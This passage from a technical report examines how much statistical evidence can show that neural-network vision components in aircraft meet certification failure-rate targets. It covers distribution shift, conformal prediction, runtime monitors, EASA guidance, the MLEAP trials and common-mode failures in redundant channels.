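The formula describes the variance of an average, so the limits in the middle rows are only approximate for rare failures. A test without failures also gives no information about ρ, because there are no errors to correlate. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, distinguishes two cases. An error may be an isolated glitch that disappears when a single pixel changes, in which case the next frame is no more likely than usual to fail. In conditions with little training data, however, errors tend to persist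 from frame to frame. The cautious choice is to count approaches, which gives the last row of the table whatever the correlation.

Even approaches may not be independent, since many lead to the same runway. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) put all images of a runway in either the training set or the validation set, because images of one runway are too similar to separate at random. Their synthetic test set has 2,212 images of 79 runways. If a network made no errors on it, the upper limit on its error probability at 95% confidence would be 0.14% if each image counted as an independent case, but 3.7% if each runway counted as one case.

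More images of the same places add little evidence. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of about 110,000 synthetic landing images from 260 major airports. About half the airports are reserved for testing, so no test runway appears in training. If the airport is the independent unit, a test on 130 airports with no failures gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the failure probability. The airports are also busy ones with good satellite imagery, not a random sample of the places where an aircraft might land.

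### When no input is much likelier in operation

The total variation bound is so strict because it allows for inputs that never occur in testing. A developer who can rule these out gets a better bound. If no input is more than M times as likely in operation as in testing, the failure probability in operation is at most M times that in testing, because each failing input contributes at most M times as much.

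Suppose again that fog rises from 1% of approaches to 5%, and that foggy images look the same as before. Then M is 5, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in testing becomes at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ in operation, whereas the total variation bound only limits it to about 4%. A developer could compensate by running five times as many tests, 15 billion instead of 3 billion. This doesn't work for the sand example, because no finite M exists there.

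Any particular M is hard to justify for images. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines the same assumption in studies that compare treated and untreated people. It shows that limiting the ratio in both directions caps how well any classifier can tell the two groups apart. A safety claim needs only the upper limit M. Under that limit, no classifier can be right more than 1 − 1/(2M) of the time on an equal mixture of test and operational images. If some network can tell them apart with 99.9% accuracy, perhaps from sensor noise or the style of a simulator, M is at least 500.

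Small differences also multiply across features. If an image had 1,000 independent features, each at most 1.01 times as likely to take any given value in operation as in the test data, M could be as high as 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A single feature can be enough to make M infinite. If brightness followed bell curves of the same width in both settings, but its average was slightly higher in operation, the ratio would grow without limit as images got brighter.

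D'Amour and colleagues also describe how to avoid this problem by assuming that the two populations differ only in a short summary of each case. For a runway detector, the summary might be the weather, the time of day and the distance to the runway. The developer can then calculate M from how often each combination of these conditions occurs. But this assumes that foggy evening images from the test and from operation are otherwise alike, which is an engineering judgement about cameras and airports that the test results can't establish.

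### Measured losses under natural shift

In 2019, Recht and colleagues gave an early indication of how large shifts are in practice. They built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, following the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than overuse of the old test set. Error rates under two distributions can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them, so the distance between these two deliberately similar collections must be roughly 0.11 or more. That is about a hundred million times the distance that a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ can tolerate.

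Researchers still use ImageNet-V2 to test natural shift. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) combines it with sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs, and reports the fraction of its accuracy that a model keeps under each change.

Training larger models on far more images has not removed the problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary image edit, such as compression and changes in brightness or contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits reduced classification accuracy. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that a general-purpose vision model beat a specialised medical one on a large set of chest X-rays but was significantly weaker than specialised models on pathology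 slides. Good results in one new setting are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in another.

The runway images of Bougacha and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because five programs rendered the same planned approaches. Three were virtual globes based on satellite photographs and two were flight simulators. The researchers trained otherwise identical detectors on different combinations of sources. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on new X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four programs, although the airports and aircraft positions came from the same scenarios. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average result, which favours varied training data. The X-Plane result also shows that a good test score on one simulator's images may not carry over to images from other sources.

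Bougacha and colleagues also tested runway detectors at the edge of the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. Their domain includes a cone of permitted aircraft positions and angles in front of the runway. The tests covered 8,178 runways seen from outside the cone, with some position or angle beyond the permitted range but within twice its limits. A detector trained only on runways seen from inside the cone found 4,632 of them, while one whose training included runways seen from outside it found 7,808. The gap overstates the first detector's weakness, because its training had treated runways seen from outside the cone as background to be ignored. Still, its results inside the cone would have been a poor guide to its behaviour just outside.

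### Reweighting for a known shift

If the developers know how the inputs have shifted, they can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by the probability of its input in operation divided by its probability in calibration. If fog is five times as common in operation, each score from a foggy input counts five times. The new case is weighted in the same way, and its score is treated as infinite. The threshold is the score at which the weights, added up from the smallest score, reach a share 1 − α of the total.

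The researchers tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They set the target coverage to 90% and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases. When they resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies and airflow conditions, its coverage fell to 82.2%, so the miss rate rose from 9.8% to 17.8%. With the correct weights, coverage under the same shift rose to 90.8%.

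The correction reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration cases are foggy, but half of all approaches in operation are. Each foggy case then has a weight of 50 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5, so the effective sample size is about 40. The correction also raises the smallest usable α. On a foggy approach, the new case has 50/1,050 of the total weight, so the interval is infinite for any α below about 4.8%.

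The method assumes that the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same when the inputs shift. It also assumes that the weights match the true likelihood ratio, and *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls knowledge of this ratio the key assumption. Developers can estimate the weights from unlabelled operational images, but the estimates will be worst for conditions that are rare in the calibration data, where accurate weights matter most. Reweighting cannot correct for the sand, because there are no calibration scores for it.

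*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift, in which the frequencies of the answers change but the inputs with a given answer look the same as before. It would suit an airport where occupied runways become more common, if they still look as they did in the calibration images.

### Guarantees for drifting data

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, choose the weights in advance without assuming a known shift, for example by giving recent cases more weight than old ones. They show that, for independent cases, a shift lowers coverage by at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between the distributions of the calibration cases and that of the new case. If there is no shift, the weights do not reduce coverage. In an experiment with Australian electricity data,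 the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

The bound shows how little drift a strict target allows. Suppose the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most ε between consecutive cases, and the weights shrink geometrically with age and together count as N cases. The loss of coverage is then at most about 2εN, and the smallest usable α is about 1/N. A larger N allows a smaller α but brings in older, less relevant cases, so the sum of α and the coverage loss bound is never below about 2√(2ε). With ε = 10⁻⁶, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is about 0.3%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ would require ε to be about 10⁻¹⁹.

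These figures are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter version in which only changes in the prediction errors count, so a new colour of airport building would not matter if the network ignored buildings. But someone must still have reason to believe that the distances are small. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is meaningless when the bound on the loss is very large.

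Adaptive conformal inference needs no assumption about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate setting after every prediction:

new setting = old setting + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers the setting, which widens the next set, and each success raises it slightly. In their experiments, the step size γ was 0.005. They applied the method to forecasts of stock market volatility with a target of 90% coverage. For several stocks, a fixed setting lost coverage over long periods, such as the 2008 financial crisis in the case of Fannie Mae, while the adaptive one stayed near 90%.

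The setting always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because below 0 the set contains every answer and above 1 it contains none. The adjustments after misses and successes must therefore nearly cancel over time. After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most about 1/(γT), whatever the data.

This guarantee is of little practical use for strict targets. With γ = 0.005, it takes about 200 billion predictions to bring the difference below 10⁻⁹, or more than 600 years at ten a second. With α = 10⁻⁹, one miss also lowers the setting by 0.005, while each success raises it by only 5 × 10⁻¹². After a single miss, the system therefore reports every possible answer for the next billion predictions, or about three years at the same rate. The long-run average meets the target because the system gives these useless answers most of the time. A smaller step would shorten the useless period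 but lengthen the time needed for the average to settle.

The method also needs the true answer after each prediction. A stock trader has it by the end of the day, but an aircraft that uses a camera to estimate its position relative to the runway generally doesn't, since it would have little need for the camera if it could measure its exact position after every image.

A better algorithm could not guarantee much more. Srinivas (2025) explains in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* that, for completely arbitrary data, only sets that cover nearly everything can guarantee coverage of the next case. Coverage on average over time is possible, but an algorithm that keeps its intervals reasonably short will make several times more mistakes than the target allows on some sequences of data.

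### Bounds from unlabelled operational images

Operational images are easy to record and expensive to label, so a bound that needs no operational labels would be valuable. Ben-David and colleagues replace the total variation distance with one that data can reveal. They consider all pairs of models in the set H that training could produce, and measure how often the two disagree in each setting. Let D be the largest change in this disagreement between testing and operation. Then

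operational error ≤ test error + D + λ,

where λ is the combined error, over both settings, of the single model in H that does best on the two together. For yes-or-no classifiers, developers can estimate D by training a classifier to separate test images from operational ones.

The estimate of D has a margin that depends on the VC dimension of H, as in the bounds from training data. With a dimension of one million and a billion unlabelled images from each setting, the margin alone is about 83 percentage points. Even with a dimension of 1, reducing the margin to 10⁻⁹ would take about 1.6 × 10²¹ images from each setting.

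Developers cannot estimate λ from unlabelled data, however much they collect. If the correct answers have changed, for instance because an airport has closed a runway and painted crosses on it, images without labels will not show that a detection is now an error. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some model does well in both settings, which is reasonable when adapting a spam filter to a new user. For a safety target of 10⁻⁹, the developer would have to assume that this model's combined error, λ, is below 10⁻⁹, which is close to what they set out to prove. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that terms like λ seem inevitable in such bounds.

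### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If developers cannot bound the effect of unfamiliar inputs, they can try to detect them in flight and ignore the network's answer. Dario and colleagues built a simple out-of-distribution detector for runway images. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects an image if any of the four values falls in the extremes of the training data, for example the outermost 1%. With that setting, the four checks may reject up to 4% of ordinary images, or as many as one every 2.5 seconds at ten images a second.

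An image can pass all four checks and still be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a runway with sand on it may have ordinary brightness and plenty of edges. Cima and colleagues note that with any method that reduces an image to a few numbers, unusual values show that the image is unusual, but an unusual image can also have normal values. Correcting the image beforehand may only hide the problem, because a very dark image brightened to a normal level can still lack the detail of one taken in good light.

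Dario and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's mistakes, since networks get many unfamiliar images right and some familiar ones wrong. They therefore add a monitor that checks for signs of failure by comparing the network's internal values with those from earlier correct detections. The error detector in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) outperformed its rivals on ImageNet-V2 and on artificially corrupted images, but according to the paper, a collection of naturally difficult photographs exposes the limits of this kind of detection.

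In the sand example, a monitor would have to catch 499 of every 500 failures caused by sand to bring 5 × 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁹. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, it would have to catch about 1,500 independent failures on sandy runways without missing any. A developer who had images of those failures would already have included sand in the test set. For conditions that nobody has thought of, neither the monitor's detection rate nor the network's error rate is known.

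### A narrow operational design domain

Developers can restrict the network to clear daylight, marked runways and a defined approach cone, and have a monitor use other sensors to confirm that these conditions hold. Dario and colleagues do this with the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and inertial sensors can supply independently of the camera. The monitor's rules are explicit, so engineers can verify it like conventional software. When the conditions don't hold, the system becomes unavailable rather than unsafe, at least if handing over to the pilot is safe.

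This restriction is the most convincing answer to distribution shift because it replaces a claim about all possible images with claims about a few measurable quantities. It also exposes mistakes in the data. When Dario and colleagues checked an existing set of 12,212 training images against their approach cone, only 64% were inside it.

Test and operational distributions can differ even within the same domain, because a domain defines which conditions may occur but not how often. In its guidance, EASA separately asks for data that represent the domain. Bougacha and colleagues drew aircraft positions uniformly from the permitted ranges, including sideways angles of up to 3 degrees, whereas real approaches presumably cluster near the centreline. If the real angles followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees, M for the angle alone would be about 10. If all six position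 and attitude quantities were similarly concentrated and independent, M would be almost 800,000. Developers can avoid this mismatch by using recorded flight paths, which the image generator of Bougacha and colleagues accepts. They can also keep comparing the fleet's recorded conditions with those in the test set and extend the tests when the two diverge.

A monitor can only check what its sensors measure. The domain of Dario and colleagues requires clear daylight and no fog, but their image data had no weather information, so their domain monitor checked only the cone. Because the aircraft's position does not reveal fog, blur or noise, they added these artificially to the test images to see whether the other monitors would detect them. Sensors for visibility or the angle of the sun could let a domain monitor check some of these conditions. But no list of sensors covers every way a runway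 can look different, and each condition a developer adds creates more combinations that need test cases.

The safety case also includes the handover, so the handover's failure probability needs evidence too. Cima and colleagues point out that a taxiing aircraft can brake, but that standing still on a runway may not be safe. They add that recognizing danger can be as hard as the original task, and that even a perfect monitor does not make the network perform that task. A landing aid that hands over whenever conditions are unusual leaves the pilot without help on the approaches where help might matter most.

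## Aviation guidance and trials: from a per-image error rate to a system target

A manufacturer who has narrowed the domain and tested the network still has to convince a regulator that the error rate is low enough for the aircraft. EASA's guidance on this is fairly detailed but not yet binding. It covers how to measure a network's error rate but not how to convert that rate into a system's failure probability, so engineers have had to work that out themselves.

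### What EASA asks for

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, a list of objectives for networks that assist people or work under their oversight. Under objective LM-04, the applicant (the company seeking approval) "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA does not prescribe a confidence level or margin for these bounds.

The paper gives the VC bound as an example but says that bounds for large models are often too loose "without an unreasonable amount of training data". EASA does not rule out sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, it points to bounds from the test phase, which require a large test set in addition to the training data. In practice, meeting LM-04 for a deep network therefore means running a held-out test.

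LM-04 belongs to the planning stage, before training. Under LM-14, the applicant verifies the anticipated bound with the test data after training. If the bound comes from the test data, the same test serves both objectives, and no separate evidence is left to check the bound.

EASA bases its doubts about large models on a 2020 report that it wrote with Daedalean. According to the sequel by Cima and colleagues, that project used a visual landing guidance system as its example and produced the W-shaped process, which adds data and training steps to the conventional V-shaped development cycle. It also examined how a generalization guarantee, together with runtime monitoring and filtering, could be used in a safety assessment. The doubts still seem justified six years later. Generalization bounds have become much tighter, but even the best ones for image networks are above 1%.

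Issue 02 keeps the link to the safety assessment. The applicant measures the trained network's final performance on the test set, passes the result to the safety engineers, and repeats the measurement once the network is in the form that will run on the aircraft. The test set must not share any data points with the training data and should ideally consist of real recordings. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set. The agency does not currently accept networks that continue to learn in service.

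The applicant must also evaluate performance for every pair of parameters in the operational design domain. With ten parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, and five ranges for each, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 1,125 combinations of ranges to cover. A few thousand images would be enough to cover them and could reveal a network that fails whenever fog and low sun coincide, but they could not support a failure probability of 10⁻⁵.

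### How closely can anyone check that data are representative?

A separate objective, DM-07, concerns data quality. For representativeness, EASA wants the applicant to verify that the data were sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" from the input space. This could mean that a test set should cover the permitted conditions evenly, or that it should contain each condition as often as the fleet will meet it. Only the second reading suits a target that is an average over all flight hours.

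For simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or brightness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the sample and the expected one. At the usual 5% significance level, the gap is significant only if it exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of independent images, or about 0.0014 for a million images. But a shift of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ can double a failure probability of the same size, and detecting it would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ images. Passing the test therefore rules out large mistakes in data collection but not the small differences that matter for strict targets.

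EASA acknowledges that checking a few such quantities may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds. It also describes an idea from the 2020 report, a discriminator that estimates whether a whole data set comes from the intended distribution. Developers can check the discriminator on unlabelled data sets from inside and outside that distribution, but the outside sets can only represent differences that somebody has thought of.

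### Newer drafts, the industry standard and the FAA

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August 2026, extending the guidance to advanced automation and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in the German Aerospace Center paper *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the draft splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for bounds derived before testing and one for bounds verified afterwards. They consider learning-theory bounds still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks. The split at least makes clear which kind of evidence an applicant is offering.

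Formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. In a discussion paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an applicant has verified the model's performance, generalization and robustness. In the paper, EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk but gives no numerical threshold.

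The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to supply more of the method. A joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States is drafting it. Pai wrote in 2025 that the committee's work was still unpublished, and in August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming. Pai also says that parts of his method informed the committee's work, so his calculation may partly reflect the committee's thinking.

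EASA writes general objectives first and plans to apply them to products later, while the FAA learns from individual applications. The FAA handles novel design features through issue papers, which record the open questions in a certification project and how the agency and the manufacturer resolve them. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work, and distinguishes networks that are fixed before certification from those that keep learning. An American manufacturer therefore has no public counterpart to LM-04 to satisfy, but is less able to predict what evidence the FAA will accept.

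### The MLEAP trials

EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to find methods that would satisfy the objectives in its Concept Paper. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report. The researchers studied three tasks:

| Task | What the network does | Goal |
|---|---|---|
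| Air traffic control speech | Transcribes controllers' spoken instructions | 10% of words wrong |
| Visual inspection | Finds dents and lightning damage on aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Reproduces a table of avoidance advice | Complete agreement with the table |

The team first compared several generalization bounds on miniature networks with small data sets, then applied them to the three tasks. According to the summary of EASA's final *MLEAP* report, the bounds could give precise limits on the generalization gap for networks of moderate size, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently from one architecture to another, which made it hard to draw general conclusions. The report lists misunderstanding the bounds as a common pitfall, because some measures based on the size of the weights tend to give better scores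 to networks that do worse on new data.

Even the positive result gives only modest support for a safety target. A precise bound on the gap gives confidence that errors will be about as frequent on new data as in development. If a damage detector is wrong 5% of the time in development, the bound only confirms that it will be wrong about 5% of the time on new data. The MLEAP team also asks how the errors behind such a figure are distributed. A detector that occasionally misses a shallow dent may be acceptable, but one with the same accuracy that misses most lightning damage is not.

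The project also looked for ways to check whether data are complete and representative. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties and drew on more than 80 references, but no method they tested could isolate even some of the factors. They found the methods useful for organizing an assessment but describe the results as "fuzzy" and in need of expert analysis. They recommend supplementing generalization bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation, conformal prediction and careful study of the errors.

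### Checking every input

The collision-avoidance task allows a stronger kind of evidence because a table already gives the correct advice for every point on a grid of aircraft positions and movements. But even a reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has about 0.5 GiB. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

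Christensen and colleagues built two such systems from simplified open-source versions of the tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point. The turn network was wrong on 0.35% of about 2.2 million points, and the climb and descent network was wrong on 2.2% of about 36 million. They stored the correct answers for those errors in a small table that the system checks before running the network. Each system always matches the original table on the grid. The turn system takes up 4.8 MiB, and the climb and descent system takes up 223 MiB.

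They argue that this satisfies EASA's request for a generalization bound because the gap is zero by construction. That is correct at the grid points, but in flight the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate, so the two can differ between grid points. Other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions for their earlier design. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice is safe or that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly.

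The approach might work at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the real drone system would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the table. They measured 20 microseconds per answer on a desktop processor. At that speed, checking every point in one part would take under seven hours, although a larger network would be slower. A network that detects runways or signs in camera images still needs statistical evidence, because a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, and no table gives the right answer for each.

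### From a safety target to a requirement for each image

Pai's emergency-braking system, which warns a taxiing crew of "no entry" signs, shows how an engineer might connect such evidence to a target. The pilots are still expected to see the sign, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Flights average two signs each, so the target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai treats each sign as one taxi operation.

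The system can detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which limits how many images it can use. At 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres in the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react, and then needs about 20 metres to brake. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the system to collect its 12 images.

The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If misses are independent and each has probability q, the failure probability is

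P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 images. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1, at which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target.

Pai then calculates how many images are needed to check the network. He sets the tolerance to 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ to 10⁻³. Hoeffding's inequality gives 26,393 independent samples. He notes that this bound is pessimistic here, and a normal approximation would reduce the number to roughly 7,000.

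Requiring 6 detections is a compromise. If 5 were enough, the network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the target, but it would take fewer mistaken detections to trigger a false warning. Pai leaves false warnings for later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes his requirements too optimistic.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that misses on the 12 images are independent, since the images show the same sign from almost the same angle within 1.2 seconds. If 1% of misses have a cause that affects all 12 images, such as glare or a dirty lens, then with a miss rate of 0.1 the probability of a shared miss is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Each shared miss makes the system fail, so the failure probability is at least 10⁻³, five times the target.

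| Miss rate per image | System failure if all misses are independent | System failure if 1% of misses affect all 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.02 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If misses are assumed to be independent, as in the middle column, a network that misses 2% of images would appear to meet the 10⁻⁹ numerical target for a catastrophic failure condition just by voting over a second of video. If 1% of misses were shared by all the images, the true figure would be more than 200,000 times higher. The right-hand column falls only in proportion to the miss rate, because shared misses soon account for nearly all the failures. At Pai's requirement of 0.1, the system meets its target only if at most about 0.15% of misses, or roughly one in 670, are shared.

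Milder dependence between images also matters. Some signs, such as faded ones, may be harder to recognize than others without being invisible in every image. A beta-binomial model can represent this by letting the miss rate vary from sign to sign. Suppose the average miss rate is 0.1. If the correlation between two images of the same sign is 0.01, the system fails with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, just within the target. If the correlation is 0.1, which would not be surprising for images taken a tenth of a second apart, the probability rises to about 8 × 10⁻³, or 40 times the target.

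Pai recognizes that the images are dependent. He mainly argues that he uses the formula only to set requirements, and that developers must verify the finished system with realistic, dependent data. He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong. He concludes that any network that passes verification against the requirements will also meet the target.

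The second argument is not convincing if it relies on the per-image requirement alone. A network that misses every tenth sign in all 12 images of it meets that requirement exactly, yet the system misses one sign in ten. But Pai's list also includes a requirement that the whole system miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs. If developers verify this directly, the argument no longer depends on independence between images, and the per-image figure is just a design goal they can use to decide when a network is worth testing.

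The direct test takes about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a missed warning at 95% confidence, or about 34,500 at Pai's stricter δ of 10⁻³. Pai's 26,393 samples also have to be independent, so in the worst case each would have to come from a separate approach. For a similar effort, the direct test limits the quantity that matters, the probability of a missed warning per approach.

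Developers can find out much sooner whether the independence assumption is badly wrong. If the network missed each image independently with probability 0.1, it would miss all 12 in only one approach in a trillion. If 1% of misses were shared across all 12 images, this would happen about once in 1,000 approaches. Developers would then have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 approaches, and a single occurrence would be enough to discard the formula.

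### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Redundant programs, like redundant images, may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli's case against assuming independence drew on an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

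Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure probability was about 7 in 10,000. If failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

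A later analysis of the faults helped explain the result. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Other mistakes seemed different but caused failures on the same inputs. Keeping the teams apart prevents them from copying each other's errors, but the same parts of the problem can still be difficult for all of them.

Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three randomly chosen versions reduces the average failure probability from about 7 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. When one randomly chosen version failed, a second failed on the same input just under 2% of the time, which is a rough measure of how much the versions had in common.

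These were small student programs, so the figures may not apply to professional software or to neural networks. The shared fraction could well be larger for networks, because two networks with different architectures often learn from the same images and labels. Both then lack any condition missing from the training data, and an annotator's mistake can mislead both.

### Which severity classes redundancy brings within reach

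Suppose an aircraft has two channels that each fail once in 10,000 operations, and a dangerous failure occurs only if both fail together. The same test of about 30,000 independent operations could support that rate for both channels if neither fails during the test. If a fraction β of one channel's failures also affects the other, the joint failure probability is β × 10⁻⁴. The table shows the largest β that meets each per-operation target.

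| Severity class | Target | Largest allowed share of common failures (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | No second channel needed |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 10% |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% |

If the two channels shared the same fraction of their failures as two of Knight and Leveson's programs, β would be about 2% and the joint failure probability about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This would comfortably meet the target for a major condition but be 20 times too high for a hazardous one. Even if these channels were fully independent, they would miss the target for a catastrophic condition, because they would still fail together by chance once in 100 million operations.

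The developers also need evidence for β. To show with 95% confidence that it is at most 10%, they need about 30 independent failures of the first channel, with the second channel working in every one. At one failure in 10,000 operations, collecting 30 failures takes 300,000 operations. Testing the pair directly against the target of 10⁻⁵ also takes 300,000. The two numbers are always equal, because collecting 3/β failures at a rate of p takes 3/(βp) operations, and so does testing the pair directly against a target of βp. Redundancy can make a system much safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to show this by testing alone.

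Developers can collect failures faster by seeking out glare, worn paint and heavy rain, but the sample then no longer reflects how often each cause occurs. A second channel that works well in glare may still fail together with the first from some rarer cause. Developers would have to estimate β separately for each known cause and weight the estimates by how common the causes are.

A better option is a second channel that works on a different principle, which could be comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the airport's restricted areas. Glare does not affect satellite navigation, and engineers can develop the map software by conventional methods. The claim that β is small is then based mainly on an analysis of possible shared causes of failure, such as a newly closed taxiway missing from both the map and the training images. Regulators already accept such arguments for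 hardware, but this one cannot provide a measured value of β.

Practical work has so far stayed at the lower levels of severity. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) shows that a low-criticality learned system can meet all the objectives of the existing standards under certain assumptions about its development. According to Christensen and colleagues, the same three researchers and two co-authors have since demonstrated this for a runway sign classifier at level C, which corresponds to major failure conditions. These demonstrations concern the development process and do not measure failure rates, but they reach about the same severity level as the statistical evidence.

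For a function that acts once per flight, a single network with voting can therefore plausibly meet the target for minor failure conditions, and a few thousand independent operations can test the claim. Two redundant channels can meet the target for major conditions if they share few failures and the manufacturer can either test the pair over hundreds of thousands of operations or justify their independence on engineering grounds. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, a conventional channel has to meet nearly all of the target by itself, and the manufacturer can credit the network with only a small part of it in the safety case.

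## Methods that need fewer tests: simulation, formal verification and prior evidence

With or without redundancy, it takes about 3/p tests, all passed, to show from testing alone that a system's failure probability is below p at 95% confidence. Engineers who can't run that many need other sources of evidence, such as a simulator that produces rare conditions on demand, a proof that covers some of the inputs, or good reasons to trust the system before testing starts. Any of these can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but the result then depends on an assumption that the tests don't check.

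### Simulating dangerous conditions more often

A simulator can put the sun behind the runway in every run. Failures caused by low sun then occur far more often than in service, so each has to count for less. Importance sampling does this by giving each simulated condition x a weight w(x), its probability in operation divided by its probability in the test. The estimate from n runs is

failure probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

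where f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

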